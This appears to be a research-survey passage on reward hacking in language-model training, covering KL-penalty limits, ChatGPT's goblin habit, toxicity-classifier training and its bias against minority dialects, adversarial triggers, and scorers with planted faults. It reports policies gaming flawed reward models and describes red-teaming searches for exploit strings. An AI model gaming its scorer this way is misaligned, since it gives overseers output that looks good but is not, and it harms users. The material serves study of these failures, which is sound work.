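A limit on the average divergence per token hides this. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget the same, the average fell, but silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They recommend that developers watch the total divergence instead.

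They also had GPT-3.5 compare the quality of the transcripts. It rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat policy in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat policy in 85%. It rated the 10-nat policy above the 20-nat policy in 82%. A language model's ratings are generally weak evidence, but few people would disagree that a teacher who ignores the student is worse.

Cohen and colleagues argue more broadly that a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which only imitates human writing. A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference model would show once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the reference model overestimates how often people behave this way, and the policy exploits the error while staying within its KL budget.

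A theorem supports this for an idealised predictor that uses every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that imitates people, another behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs and then pursues the reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's. Earlier data cannot change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until the event. When the event occurs, the predictor therefore still assigns that share of probability to the reward-seeking behaviour, and a policy can switch to it while diverging from the predictor by only about Δ bits. The divergence is small when a short program can describe both the event and the reward.

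Real language models are not such predictors, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not confirm the whole argument. Silence is simple, but they have not shown that high-reward behaviour generally is. They also ran only three policies at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. The experiment does show that a model's behaviour can change drastically and become monotonous even when the total divergence is fairly small.

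### Creature words in ChatGPT

In a recent case, a reward made a commercial chatbot use particular words more often without making its text incoherent. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, people noticed that ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to Eastern Eye's *What caused ChatGPT to start using goblin references in its responses?*, an internal review found that mentions of goblins had risen by 175% and gremlins by 52%.

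OpenAI traced the habit to a personality option called "Nerdy", which was meant to sound enthusiastic and playful. During training, answers with creature words repeatedly received higher scores, although nobody intended to reward them. Eastern Eye reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

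As creature words became more common in responses with the Nerdy personality instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one can make it more likely in the other. The words were still far rarer without the instructions because they had started from a much lower level.

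OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding app, never to mention "goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

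The filtering suggests that such words can also spread through training data. If one model's answers are used to train the next, the next model learns to imitate the words even if no scorer still rewards them. A KL penalty would not remove them, because the reference model would already produce them.

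## Training against toxicity classifiers

Training a policy to write less toxic text is easier than training it to write more positive text, because most of what a language model writes is already harmless and the policy only has to avoid the exceptions. In the main published experiments, the text stayed fairly fluent and varied. The more serious side effect is on text by and about minorities, which toxicity classifiers often misclassify as abuse.

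### How RealToxicityPrompts measures a model

Most of these experiments use Perspective API as the scorer and the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark as the test. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes the version of Perspective it used as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters who labeled the training comments could call a comment toxic for being rude or for being likely to drive people away, although Jigsaw's published definition requires both.

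Gehman and colleagues built the benchmark from 100,000 sentences on web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, so abusive sentences are far more common in it than they are online. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 prompts score 0.5 or higher and count as toxic. The language model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

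The benchmark reports two numbers: the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. A small GPT-2 had these results:

| Prompts | Average highest score | At least one toxic continuation in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33% |
| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 48% |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 88% |

Both numbers describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they are higher than the figures for a single text. Without a prompt, all 25 texts come from the same distribution, so a 33% chance that at least one is toxic means that each has about a 1.6% chance of being toxic. Halving that rate would lower the 33% to 18%.

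Neither number measures whether the text makes sense. Perspective is also less reliable on text from language models than on text from people. When three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on the web documents and 80% of the time on the GPT-2 texts.

### Why lowering toxicity is easier than raising it

GPT-2's toxicity rate of 1.6% gives a rough idea of how far a policy has to move from GPT-2 to never write toxic text, or to always write it. A policy that never writes toxic text but otherwise matches GPT-2 makes each remaining text more probable by a factor of 1/0.984, so its KL divergence from GPT-2 is log(1/0.984), or 0.016 nats. A policy that writes only GPT-2's toxic texts, in their original proportions, makes each of them about 63 times as probable, which is a divergence of 4.1 nats. This is the smallest divergence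 possible for a policy that always writes toxic text.

The first updates also differ between rewarding low toxicity and rewarding high toxicity. In a made-up batch of 128 texts, two have a toxicity of 0.9 and the others 0.05, so the average is about 0.06. If the reward is low toxicity, training pushes the two toxic texts down in proportion to 0.84 and each harmless text up in proportion to 0.013, which spreads the gains over 126 texts on all kinds of subjects. If the reward is high toxicity, the signs are reversed and training pushes up only the two toxic texts. The words and subjects in those two texts become more likely, and the next batch probably contains more of them. A policy rewarded for toxicity could therefore settle early on a few words or themes.

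Training against a toxicity classifier does not have to make the text less varied, since a KL divergence of 4.1 nats is well within the 6 to 10 nats that OpenAI allowed its GPT-2 policies. If every toxic text earned the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty would keep the original variety of those texts. But real scores differ, and a weak penalty magnifies the effect of those differences on the policy.

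Rewarding low toxicity can also produce degenerate text. If the score is the only reward, the best policy writes only the least toxic text for each prompt, even when other texts score almost as well. Korbak and colleagues warn that such training can end in "a single nonsensical but at least nontoxic sequence", though they give this as an illustration, not a measured result. The usual reward, 1 minus Perspective's score, makes this outcome less likely because it is bounded, and lowering a harmless text's toxicity from 0.05 to 0.01 adds only 0.04.

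A toxicity classifier also isn't designed to score informative answers above evasive ones such as "I don't know", which contain no insults. It would presumably give an empty reply nearly the full reward, whereas the sentiment classifier in the teacher experiment gave an empty reply half.

### Quark and PPO

The most detailed results come from *Quark* (2022), in which Lu, Welleck and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They compared PPO with their own method, also called Quark. Both methods used 1 minus Perspective's toxicity score as the reward and included a KL penalty.

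Quark is a form of reinforcement learning that works more like ordinary language-model training than PPO does. The policy writes continuations, and the program sorts them by reward into five equal groups. It puts a special token in front of each prompt to mark the group, then trains the policy to predict the texts in all five, so the policy learns what both good and bad continuations look like. To get a harmless continuation, the program uses the token for the best group. It adds the new continuations to the earlier ones and repeats the cycle.

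The table shows results for 10,000 non-toxic test prompts. Perplexity is computed with a larger GPT-2. The last column is the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text.

| Model | Average highest toxicity | At least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
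| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

Toxicity fell by more than half on the first measure and by over 90% on the second, with only a small loss of variety. PPO raised perplexity by about a quarter. Older methods that steer GPT-2 with a classifier or other language models produced more toxic text and had higher perplexity. DExperts, for example, had a 12.8% chance of producing at least one toxic text and a perplexity of 32.4.

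Lu and colleagues do not report results over several random seeds, so the small difference between Quark and PPO could be partly due to chance. The large drop in toxicity from GPT-2 is harder to explain by chance.

Lu and colleagues also ran Quark without the KL penalty, and removing it made little difference. On the validation prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text was 3.1% without the penalty and 3.5% with it. Perplexity was 13.3 without it and 12.7 with it, and the share of distinct word pairs was 0.79 in both cases. This fits the argument that a policy can become harmless without moving far from the original model. But Quark keeps training on its own mediocre and bad continuations as well as good ones, which probably holds it near ordinary text even without a penalty. PPO has no such restraint, and the study did not include a PPO run without the penalty.

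Training only on the best fifth of the continuations did damage the text. The chance of a toxic text fell further, to 1.4%, but perplexity rose to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs dropped to 0.43, a steeper loss of variety than in the RL4LMs policy trained to recommend films. Repeated selection is a likely cause. If each round kept only the best fifth of the texts from the round before, two rounds would leave the best 4% of GPT-2's original output, and four rounds the best 0.16%. Quark's pool also keeps older texts, which slows this narrowing. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting to the top-scoring texts.

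A policy's writing can lose variety even when nearly everything it originally wrote was acceptable. The further reduction in toxicity was tiny compared with the loss of variety. Once the abusive texts are gone, training can only favor some harmless texts over others, based on differences in score that may mean nothing to a reader.

Lu and colleagues also used both methods to change sentiment, a useful comparison because neither positive nor negative text is rare. After neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations half the time. PPO raised this to 94% when the reward was for positive sentiment and lowered it to 4% when it was for negative sentiment. Perplexity was 15.2 with the positive reward and 15.5 with the negative one, and the shares of distinct word pairs were 0.80 and 0.81. The text suffered about equally in both directions, as expected under the asymmetry argument. They did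 not try to raise toxicity, so their experiments leave the other half of the argument untested.

### What the continuations look like

The continuations printed in *Quark* suggest that the policies often avoid toxicity by writing about duller subjects. Given a prompt about why "the Muslims were unable to" do something, GPT-2 continues with an execution and a slaughter, while Quark writes about a lack of infrastructure for a city. Quark's text is similarly bland but sensible after a prompt about President Obama and hate crimes legislation, where it adds that he would see "that the law is applied fairly".

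PPO's four printed continuations in the toxicity experiment also stay on the subject. Those in the sentiment experiment, where the classifier was trained on film reviews, do so less consistently. After a prompt that ranks Americans second to Western Europeans, PPO's continuation mentions Japanese car ownership and then breaks into "My first gripe with this film". Another prompt, "I know I'm not even", leads to a remark about an actor. A few printed samples are weak evidence, but the difference is plausible because the sentiment reward favours a kind of text that may not fit the prompt, while almost any ordinary continuation scores well for low toxicity.

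Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations for 100 prompts. Raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They had no preference in the other 72%, unsurprisingly, since most of GPT-2's texts are harmless. Raters also slightly preferred Quark's text for relevance (22% to 14%) and fluency (26% to 19%), so the training evidently did not make individual texts worse.

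Raters were split evenly between Quark and PPO on toxicity, with 12% for each. This is one of two ties on RealToxicityPrompts in the table from Lu and colleagues, although they claim that people rated Quark less toxic than every other method. On prompts for fiction, Quark beat PPO by 15% to 8%.

### Rewarding each sentence

One score for a whole text gives the policy no information about which sentence was abusive. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes a remedy that also uses Perspective. The program scores the text again after each new sentence and rewards the change:

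$$r_j = T(y_1 \cdots y_{j-1}) - T(y_1 \cdots y_j)$$

Here T is the toxicity score and y_j is the j-th sentence. Suppose the score is 0 before the first sentence and then 0.05, 0.60 and 0.40 after each of the first three. The rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.20, so the second sentence receives most of the penalty.

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the total is −0.40, the negative of the final score. A single reward of 1 minus the final score would be 0.60, and it is always 1 higher than the total of the sentence rewards. If the program does not discount later rewards, sentence rewards therefore change when the policy is rewarded but not which text gets the highest total. In the experiment, sentence rewards lowered toxicity in fewer training steps than a single reward and kept the text more fluent.

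However, they cannot correct errors in the scorer's output. In the example, the third sentence receives a positive reward for diluting an insult that it still contains.

### High scores that people dispute

Before these experiments with reinforcement learning, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had already questioned what a very low toxicity score is worth. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and three methods, none of which was reinforcement learning:

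- They removed documents from the training data if Perspective scored them above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents.
- They had the finished model write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none qualified.
- They used PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state during writing to lower a toxicity classifier's score.

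On non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 44% to 5% with output filtering alone, and to 1% when this was combined with the strictest data filter. The output filter also limits how strange the text can become. It chooses from at most four texts, so it can make a text at most four times as probable as before, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning has no such limit.

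Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, and their average rating roughly tracked the average Perspective score. But they often found nothing toxic in the texts that still scored high after strong detoxification, probably because the methods remove clearly toxic text more easily than false alarms. Suppose Perspective flags 28 texts, 18 of them correctly. If detoxification removes 17 of those 18 but only half of the 10 false alarms, six flagged texts remain and only one is toxic. Reducing the score further would then mostly remove harmless text.

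Some false alarms arose because the benchmark cuts texts off after a fixed number of tokens, which can split a word and leave a fragment such as "ass". Welbl and colleagues therefore also tested longer texts with the incomplete last sentence removed. Human and automatic ratings tended to agree more on longer texts. A policy trained with Perspective on the short texts could learn to avoid harmless words that might leave an offensive fragment when cut off.

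Long texts create a different problem for training. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit its documentation did not mention. Twenty tokens fit easily within that limit, but with longer texts the reward would not depend on anything after the first 501 characters.

### Losing text by and about minorities

Toxicity classifiers raise more false alarms on some subjects than on others. In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. Words for minority groups are common in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Classifiers also give higher scores, on average, to text in African-American English.

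A made-up example shows what such an error can do under a KL penalty. Suppose 5% of the reference model's continuations mention a minority group and are harmless, but the classifier gives them a toxicity of 0.30 and all other texts 0.05. At β = 0.5, the best policy mentions the group in 3.1% of its texts. At β = 0.05, it does so in about 0.035%, or one text in 2,800. The texts are still fluent and varied in wording, and their toxicity score is excellent. Someone who reads a few samples would probably not notice that the group is almost never mentioned.

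Welbl and colleagues found a loss of this kind with their methods. Detoxified models assigned lower probability to human-written text, and the loss was disproportionately large for text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar tests of earlier methods, which also did not use reinforcement learning. These tests measured perplexity on existing tweets instead of having the models write anything. For tweets in White-aligned English, perplexity rose sharply on toxic ones, as intended, and slightly on harmless ones. Further tests used harmless tweets in African-American English and tweets that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims. Part of the rise in perplexity probably came from the methods' training on online comments, which differ from tweets. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) later summarized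 the tests in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* as showing that detoxification made the models worse at representing the language of marginalized communities. Stronger detoxification made the bias worse.

These results come from filtering and steering, so they do not prove that PPO has the same effect. But it probably does, because all these methods rely on a classifier to measure toxicity, and reinforcement learning optimizes for the classifier's score at least as strongly.

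Faal and colleagues tried to improve the toxicity classifier instead of the training algorithm. They trained a classifier on about 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had released for research on unintended bias, using several related tasks at once so that it would rely less on words for identities. They then used its score as the reward to train the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with a method based on PPO and a KL penalty. For each prompt, they compared the score of a sampled continuation with the score of the continuation the policy produces when it always picks the most likely token. If both are harmless, the difference is close to zero and the update barely changes the policy.

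They report less toxicity than earlier methods on RealToxicityPrompts and on BOLD, a collection of about 23,000 prompts on subjects including gender, race and religion. The approach is sensible because a better scorer removes the incentive to avoid a subject, while a stronger KL penalty only weakens it. However, the claimed improvement is based on automatic measures. A policy that is less toxic when prompted about a religious group may also still bring up that group on its own less often than before.

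### A scorer that changed over time

Results from different years are hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version in 2023. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another toxicity benchmark.

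The comparison between Quark and GPT-2 depends on Perspective scoring text consistently over time. Lu and colleagues queried Perspective between January and May 2022 but copied the figures for GPT-2 and most other methods from an earlier paper. If Perspective had become more lenient in the meantime, part of the drop from 52% to 4.4% or 3.5% would not be due to training. Such a change is unlikely to explain most of the drop, and the human comparisons also favoured Quark over GPT-2. The comparison between PPO and Quark is safer because Lu and colleagues produced both sets of results.

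Hartmann and colleagues also object to using one tool to select training data, supply labels and evaluate the finished model. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic and is used for both training and evaluation, a model that avoids the dialect gets a better score. In their survey of research that used Perspective, 29 papers used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Lu and colleagues used it as both the reward and an evaluation measure, which makes their human ratings especially important.

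When Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to repeat these training runs exactly. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but reinforcement learning needs scores for text the policy has just written. A substitute could be trained on the archived scores, though it would probably reproduce their biases. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and has similar problems. Newer open models such as Llama Guard let researchers write their own definition of harmful text into the prompt. This gives researchers more control over the reward, but results from projects with different definitions would again be hard to compare.

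### When toxicity earns the reward

Researchers sometimes reward offensive text to find a chatbot's weaknesses before its users do. In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained one language model to write questions that would provoke offensive replies from another. With a weak KL penalty, the first model ended up writing nearly identical questions.

The reward in that case depended on the chatbot's reply, so the questions did not have to be offensive themselves. A single question that reliably provoked an offensive reply could get a high reward every time. Repeats of that question don't help someone who wants a list of different weaknesses, but the scorer rates each exchange separately, so they get as much reward as the first.

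When OpenAI accidentally trained a language model with a reversed reward, the model also came to produce a single kind of offensive text, although its reward model scored sentiment rather than toxicity.

A model can learn to produce toxic text without such narrow training. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents, using ordinary next-token prediction. The chance that at least one of 25 unprompted texts was toxic rose from 33% to 93%, which corresponds to a rise from about one toxic text in 63 to about one in ten. This model had many different human-written examples to imitate, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning has only its own successes, which are rare at the start.

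## What the repeated words show about the classifier

OpenAI's training on a classifier's score produced the string "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rates 99.97% positive. A reader would not call that string positive. The usual inference is that the string is direct evidence of what the classifier learned, and that its concept of a positive text seems to differ from the reader's.

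Ziegler and colleagues report an average score of +8.0. Since every printed sample is the same string, that string probably scores about +8.0 itself.

A human reader and the classifier disagree more about confidence than about which label fits better. The classifier has only two labels and has to divide 100% between them. Under the same rule, a person might well pick "positive" for the other policy's strings, which contain "Love this ride", and perhaps even for a string with three "easily"s, but no sensible person would claim to be 99.97% sure.

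The conclusion is true in a weak sense, because the classifier and readers disagree about this string. But people usually mean that the classifier also relies on something other than meaning when it rates ordinary reviews. This stronger claim doesn't follow from the string, because a classifier could agree with readers about every real review and still give +8.0 to nonsense.

### Three explanations for a near-certain score

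The classifier may weigh words and ignore how they fit together. In the simplest classifier of this kind, called naive Bayes, every word has a fixed weight. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the log odds are the sum of the weights:

$$s = \sum_i w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{positive})}{P(x \mid \text{negative})}$$

Here P(x | positive) is the frequency of the word x in positive reviews. If "easily" is three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, its weight is log 3, or about 1.1, and three copies add 3.3 to the log odds. The sum counts each copy as independent evidence, as if three different customers had written "easily". Real reviews seldom repeat a word like this, so such a classifier can still rate them fairly accurately. OpenAI's classifier is a transformer, which can take word order into account, but it may have learned to rely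 mostly on individual words because that was enough for most reviews.

A different explanation is that the classifier was not trained on anything like these strings, so its score for them is arbitrary extrapolation. Training fits the network's scores to the labels of real reviews, but many functions fit those labels about equally well and give very different scores to strings that nobody would write. Ordinary classifier training does not push the score for unfamiliar text toward even odds.

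Training may also have stopped before finding the text that the classifier scores highest. PPO reinforces what the policy already writes, so it can settle on the first string that scores well. The highest-scoring text might be quite different, perhaps even a rave review in good English. The matching averages of OpenAI's two policies are weak evidence against this. But if trillions of strings score about equally well, the one a policy settles on depends mostly on chance during training.

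These explanations can all be true at once. "Easily" could have a real link to favourable reviews, three copies in a row are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and a different run might have repeated "perfectly" instead.

### OpenAI's strings, word by word

Ziegler and colleagues printed the strings without analysing the words, so any account of them is interpretation. Some words could plausibly come from product reviews, where "love this" is a natural opening. Customers write that a shelf assembles "easily" or that a charger works "instantly". "Sound" could come from reviews of headphones, and "ride" from reviews of bicycles or pushchairs.

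Other repeated words are harder to link to praise. "Tightly" has no clear sentiment, and "initially" often comes before a complaint, as in "initially it worked well". The two policies' samples contain nine adverbs ending in "-ly", including "relatively", "equally" and "particularly", and it seems unlikely that customers use all nine mainly in praise. Neural networks tend to represent similar words similarly, so the classifier's high score for "easily" may have carried over to adverbs in general, and so may the policy's tendency to write it.

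"Liam" has no obvious link to satisfaction. It appears in at least four of the six samples from the policy with the entropy bonus, usually just before "! Love this ride", and in another sample "Chloe" takes its place. The name may reflect the policy more than the classifier. Both policies started from a model trained on novels, where first names are common, so "Liam" would have been easy to produce. Alternatively, parents may have named their children in happy reviews of ride-on toys, which would also explain "ride". There is no evidence for this second explanation, and it is so easy to invent a link for almost any word that finding one proves little.

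The fragment "prisingly" is even harder to explain as a favourable word. Customers don't write "prisinglyprisingly", although "surprisingly good" is a common phrase in reviews and one sample contains the whole word "surprisingly". If the classifier gives the fragment a high score, it is extrapolating from a rare piece of a word, or from the complete word, to a use that was not in its training data.

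If the classifier's score were a sum of word weights and training had found the highest-scoring string, the policy would repeat the highest-weighted word throughout. But the policy without the bonus wrote "These", "sound", "flowed", "instantly" and "easily". So either the classifier does more than add up word weights, or training did not find the highest-scoring string.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

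Each explanation predicts something different about what happens to the score when someone changes the string, the classifier or the search:

| Test | If the classifier weighs words | If the score is extrapolation | If the search stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words | Score barely changes | Score may change a lot | No clear prediction |
| Delete one word at a time | Removing favourable words lowers the score most | Removing words with no sentiment can matter as much | Some deletions raise the score |
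| Rescore with a classifier trained separately on the same reviews | Score stays high | Score often drops | No clear prediction |
| Train the policy again with new random seeds | The same few words return | Strings vary | Strings vary, and so do their scores |
| Search for high-scoring strings directly | Favourable words dominate | Meaningless strings do as well as favourable words | Higher-scoring strings turn up |

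Ziegler and colleagues report none of these tests for their strings. Shuffling an ungrammatical string would reveal little. Shuffling real reviews and measuring whether the classifier's accuracy falls would be more informative, because it tests whether the classifier relies on individual words rather than their order, while keeping the vocabulary of real reviews.

Rescoring has a similar limit, because two classifiers trained on the same reviews will share any misleading pattern in those reviews. A score that stays high therefore shows that both classifiers learned the same thing from the data, which may or may not be what a reader means by positive. A classifier trained on different texts, such as film reviews, would help show whether the pattern is specific to Amazon reviews.

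### Direct search for trigger words

Researchers can search the classifier's inputs directly, without training a policy. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences that would change a classifier's prediction on any text they were added to. They started with a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of film reviews. They then computed how a small change to each filler word's internal representation would affect the classifier's error, used this to pick promising replacements from the whole vocabulary, and repeated these steps until the sequence stopped improving.

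An unrestricted search for words that turn a negative review positive would just return words like "amazing". Wallace and colleagues considered this uninteresting, so they used a word list to ban sentiment words. The search still succeeded. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the front of positive reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to negative reviews reduced it from 86.6% to 23.6%.

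Like OpenAI's strings, these sequences contain names. Fiennes is an actor's surname and Blutarsky is a character in the comedy *Animal House*, so names can strongly affect a sentiment classifier. Some names could be linked to positive reviews by chance. If 1,000 names each occur in five reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews overall, about 31 names will occur only in positive ones. A classifier can learn these coincidences along with real signs of approval. "Liam" may be an example, although the name is probably too common for so few reviews to determine its weight.

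Wallace and colleagues traced triggers back to the training data most clearly in a task where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one classifier label as contradictions 99.43% of the sentences that did follow from the first. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions. Adding it also reduced the accuracy of a second classifier, which had not been used in the search for triggers, from 90.88% to 0.50% on such sentences. This is good evidence that the classifiers weigh individual words, because the trigger matches the training statistics and works on both classifiers.

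The evidence was more mixed for programs that answer questions about a paragraph. Some trigger words, such as "because" for "why" questions, often appeared near correct answers in the training data, but others never did. Shuffling the words usually made a trigger much less effective, though the best of several shuffles came close to the original. Deleting any word weakened the trigger on the program it was made for. On a different program, a shortened trigger for "why" questions succeeded 72.9% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the full one, so part of the full trigger had evidently been tailored to quirks of the first program.

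Wallace and colleagues also restarted the search several times and ended with similar losses, which they took to mean that several effective triggers exist. So the particular words depend partly on the search. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) used a search that favours natural-looking text and found triggers that were both effective and natural to human readers. A classifier that responds to gibberish may respond just as strongly to fluent text, but an unconstrained search does not favour fluent text.

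### Sudoku scorers with known faults

With real language, nobody knows for certain why a classifier gives a string a high score. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues avoided this problem in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) by using Sudoku puzzles written as sequences of digits. The policy received the first part of a grid and wrote the rest. A neural scorer estimated the probability that the finished grid was valid, and a program could check exactly whether it was. By choosing the scorer's training data, the researchers could plant a particular fault and watch the policy exploit it.

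In one experiment by Pang and colleagues, the scorer learned from a million grids, of which 500 were invalid but labeled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The scorer was 99.3% accurate on test grids from the same source, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was given. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labeled valid, including the 500 bad ones, got 74.7% right. The bad labels, 0.05% of the total, had little effect on imitation compared with the damage they did to reinforcement learning.

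In another experiment, every label was correct but every training grid ended in 1. The scorer accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in a different digit. The policy's average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

The policies in both experiments earned high rewards with mostly invalid grids, but for different reasons. The scorer in the first experiment had learned a false rule from its data, while the scorer in the second had no data about the grids it misjudged. Someone who sees only the output can't tell which cause is responsible. High test accuracy also offers little reassurance, because the test grids had the same bias as the training grids.

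Pang and colleagues then trained a Chinese–English translation system with a scorer that judged each token. In translations that human experts had checked for errors, 98.3% of the ellipses had no error marked. During training, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose above three-quarters. In other runs of the scorer and the translation system, the favoured text was "conduct" or "in accordance with". One system wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" about a virus.

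This comes close to the test with new seeds. The scorers learned from the same marked translations, but the trigger word changed between runs. "Conduct" was in fact associated with correct translations, since about 95% of its occurrences had no error marked. But it made up only 0.01% of all tokens, so many other words could have worked equally well. Both the scorer and the policy changed between runs, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them was responsible. If OpenAI had trained a second classifier and policy, the repeated word could easily have been something other than "Liam".

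Repetition seems to be a different sort of failure, caused by a lack of repetitive text in the classifier's training data. Pang and colleagues also trained a German–English system on BLEURT, a scorer of translation quality. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, meaning that over 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. On long passages, BLEURT gave such translations an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for translations with little repetition. Repetition was therefore neither penalised nor clearly rewarded, and the system's long translations became more repetitive as training went on. A classifier of Amazon reviews has probably also seen few repetitive examples, so even if it has good reason to favour "easily", it has had little opportunity to learn that using the word three times is odd.

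### Larger reward models

OpenAI's classifier had only six small layers, and larger reward models score isolated words more sensibly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. Scoring every token ensures that the search finds the highest-scoring one, which was "LOVE" for a model with 2 billion parameters and "freedom" for one with 3 billion.

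The scores also depended on the question. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones. A plain sum of word weights would rank the answers the same way for both questions, so these reward models use the prompt. One of the exceptions was the name of a religious minority, which was among the lowest-scoring answers to both questions. This suggests that its low score came from the word itself rather than its meaning as an answer.

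Longer answers were stranger, though Christian and colleagues could not score every combination of several tokens and instead used a search much like that of Wallace and colleagues. The single token "LOVE" had scored 4.56, but with a pair of asterisks on either side, a common code for bold type, it scored 9.05. Under the usual preference formula, that gap means a person would prefer the version with asterisks about 99% of the time, which is absurd for a one-word answer.

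For the question without "in one word", a search that started from a row of x's ended with an ungrammatical string that scored 9.68 and includes "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!". A search that started from a sensible sentence about everyone having their own preferences also ended with an ungrammatical string, which scored 9.34 and includes "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". The wording differed, but both strings are full of warm words. That fits a scorer that rewards warmth, a recognisable feature of a good answer, but does little to penalise bad grammar, at least among the strings the search reached.

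The reward models also differ from one another. Christian and colleagues had them rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. Based on the average correlation, two models would put a randomly chosen pair in the same order about 78% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about mathematics and minds. High average agreement is weak evidence that models agree on the top item, which a policy trained without restraint would end up producing.

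Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, made disagreement between scorers the goal of training. Their policy earned

$$R(x,y) = r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

as long as r₁, the score from the reward model under attack, was above the average for ordinary answers. The second term, with λ usually above 1, rewards the policy for finding text that another reward model dislikes. The method succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Some of the successful answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

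In a controlled version, the two reward models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the order of their training data. A separate, larger reward model served as the standard of quality. On all 128 test prompts, the policy found text that the first model rated above average and the larger model rated far below average. A pattern in the comparisons should have affected both smaller models alike, so such large disagreements suggest extrapolation instead.

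However, the policy was trained to find disagreement, so this result shows that such texts exist, but not that most high-scoring texts are like them. When Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a policy for too long on one reward model, only 1.3% of its answers met the same strict definition of failure. That policy was presumably still trained with a KL penalty, which would have kept its text closer to ordinary answers.

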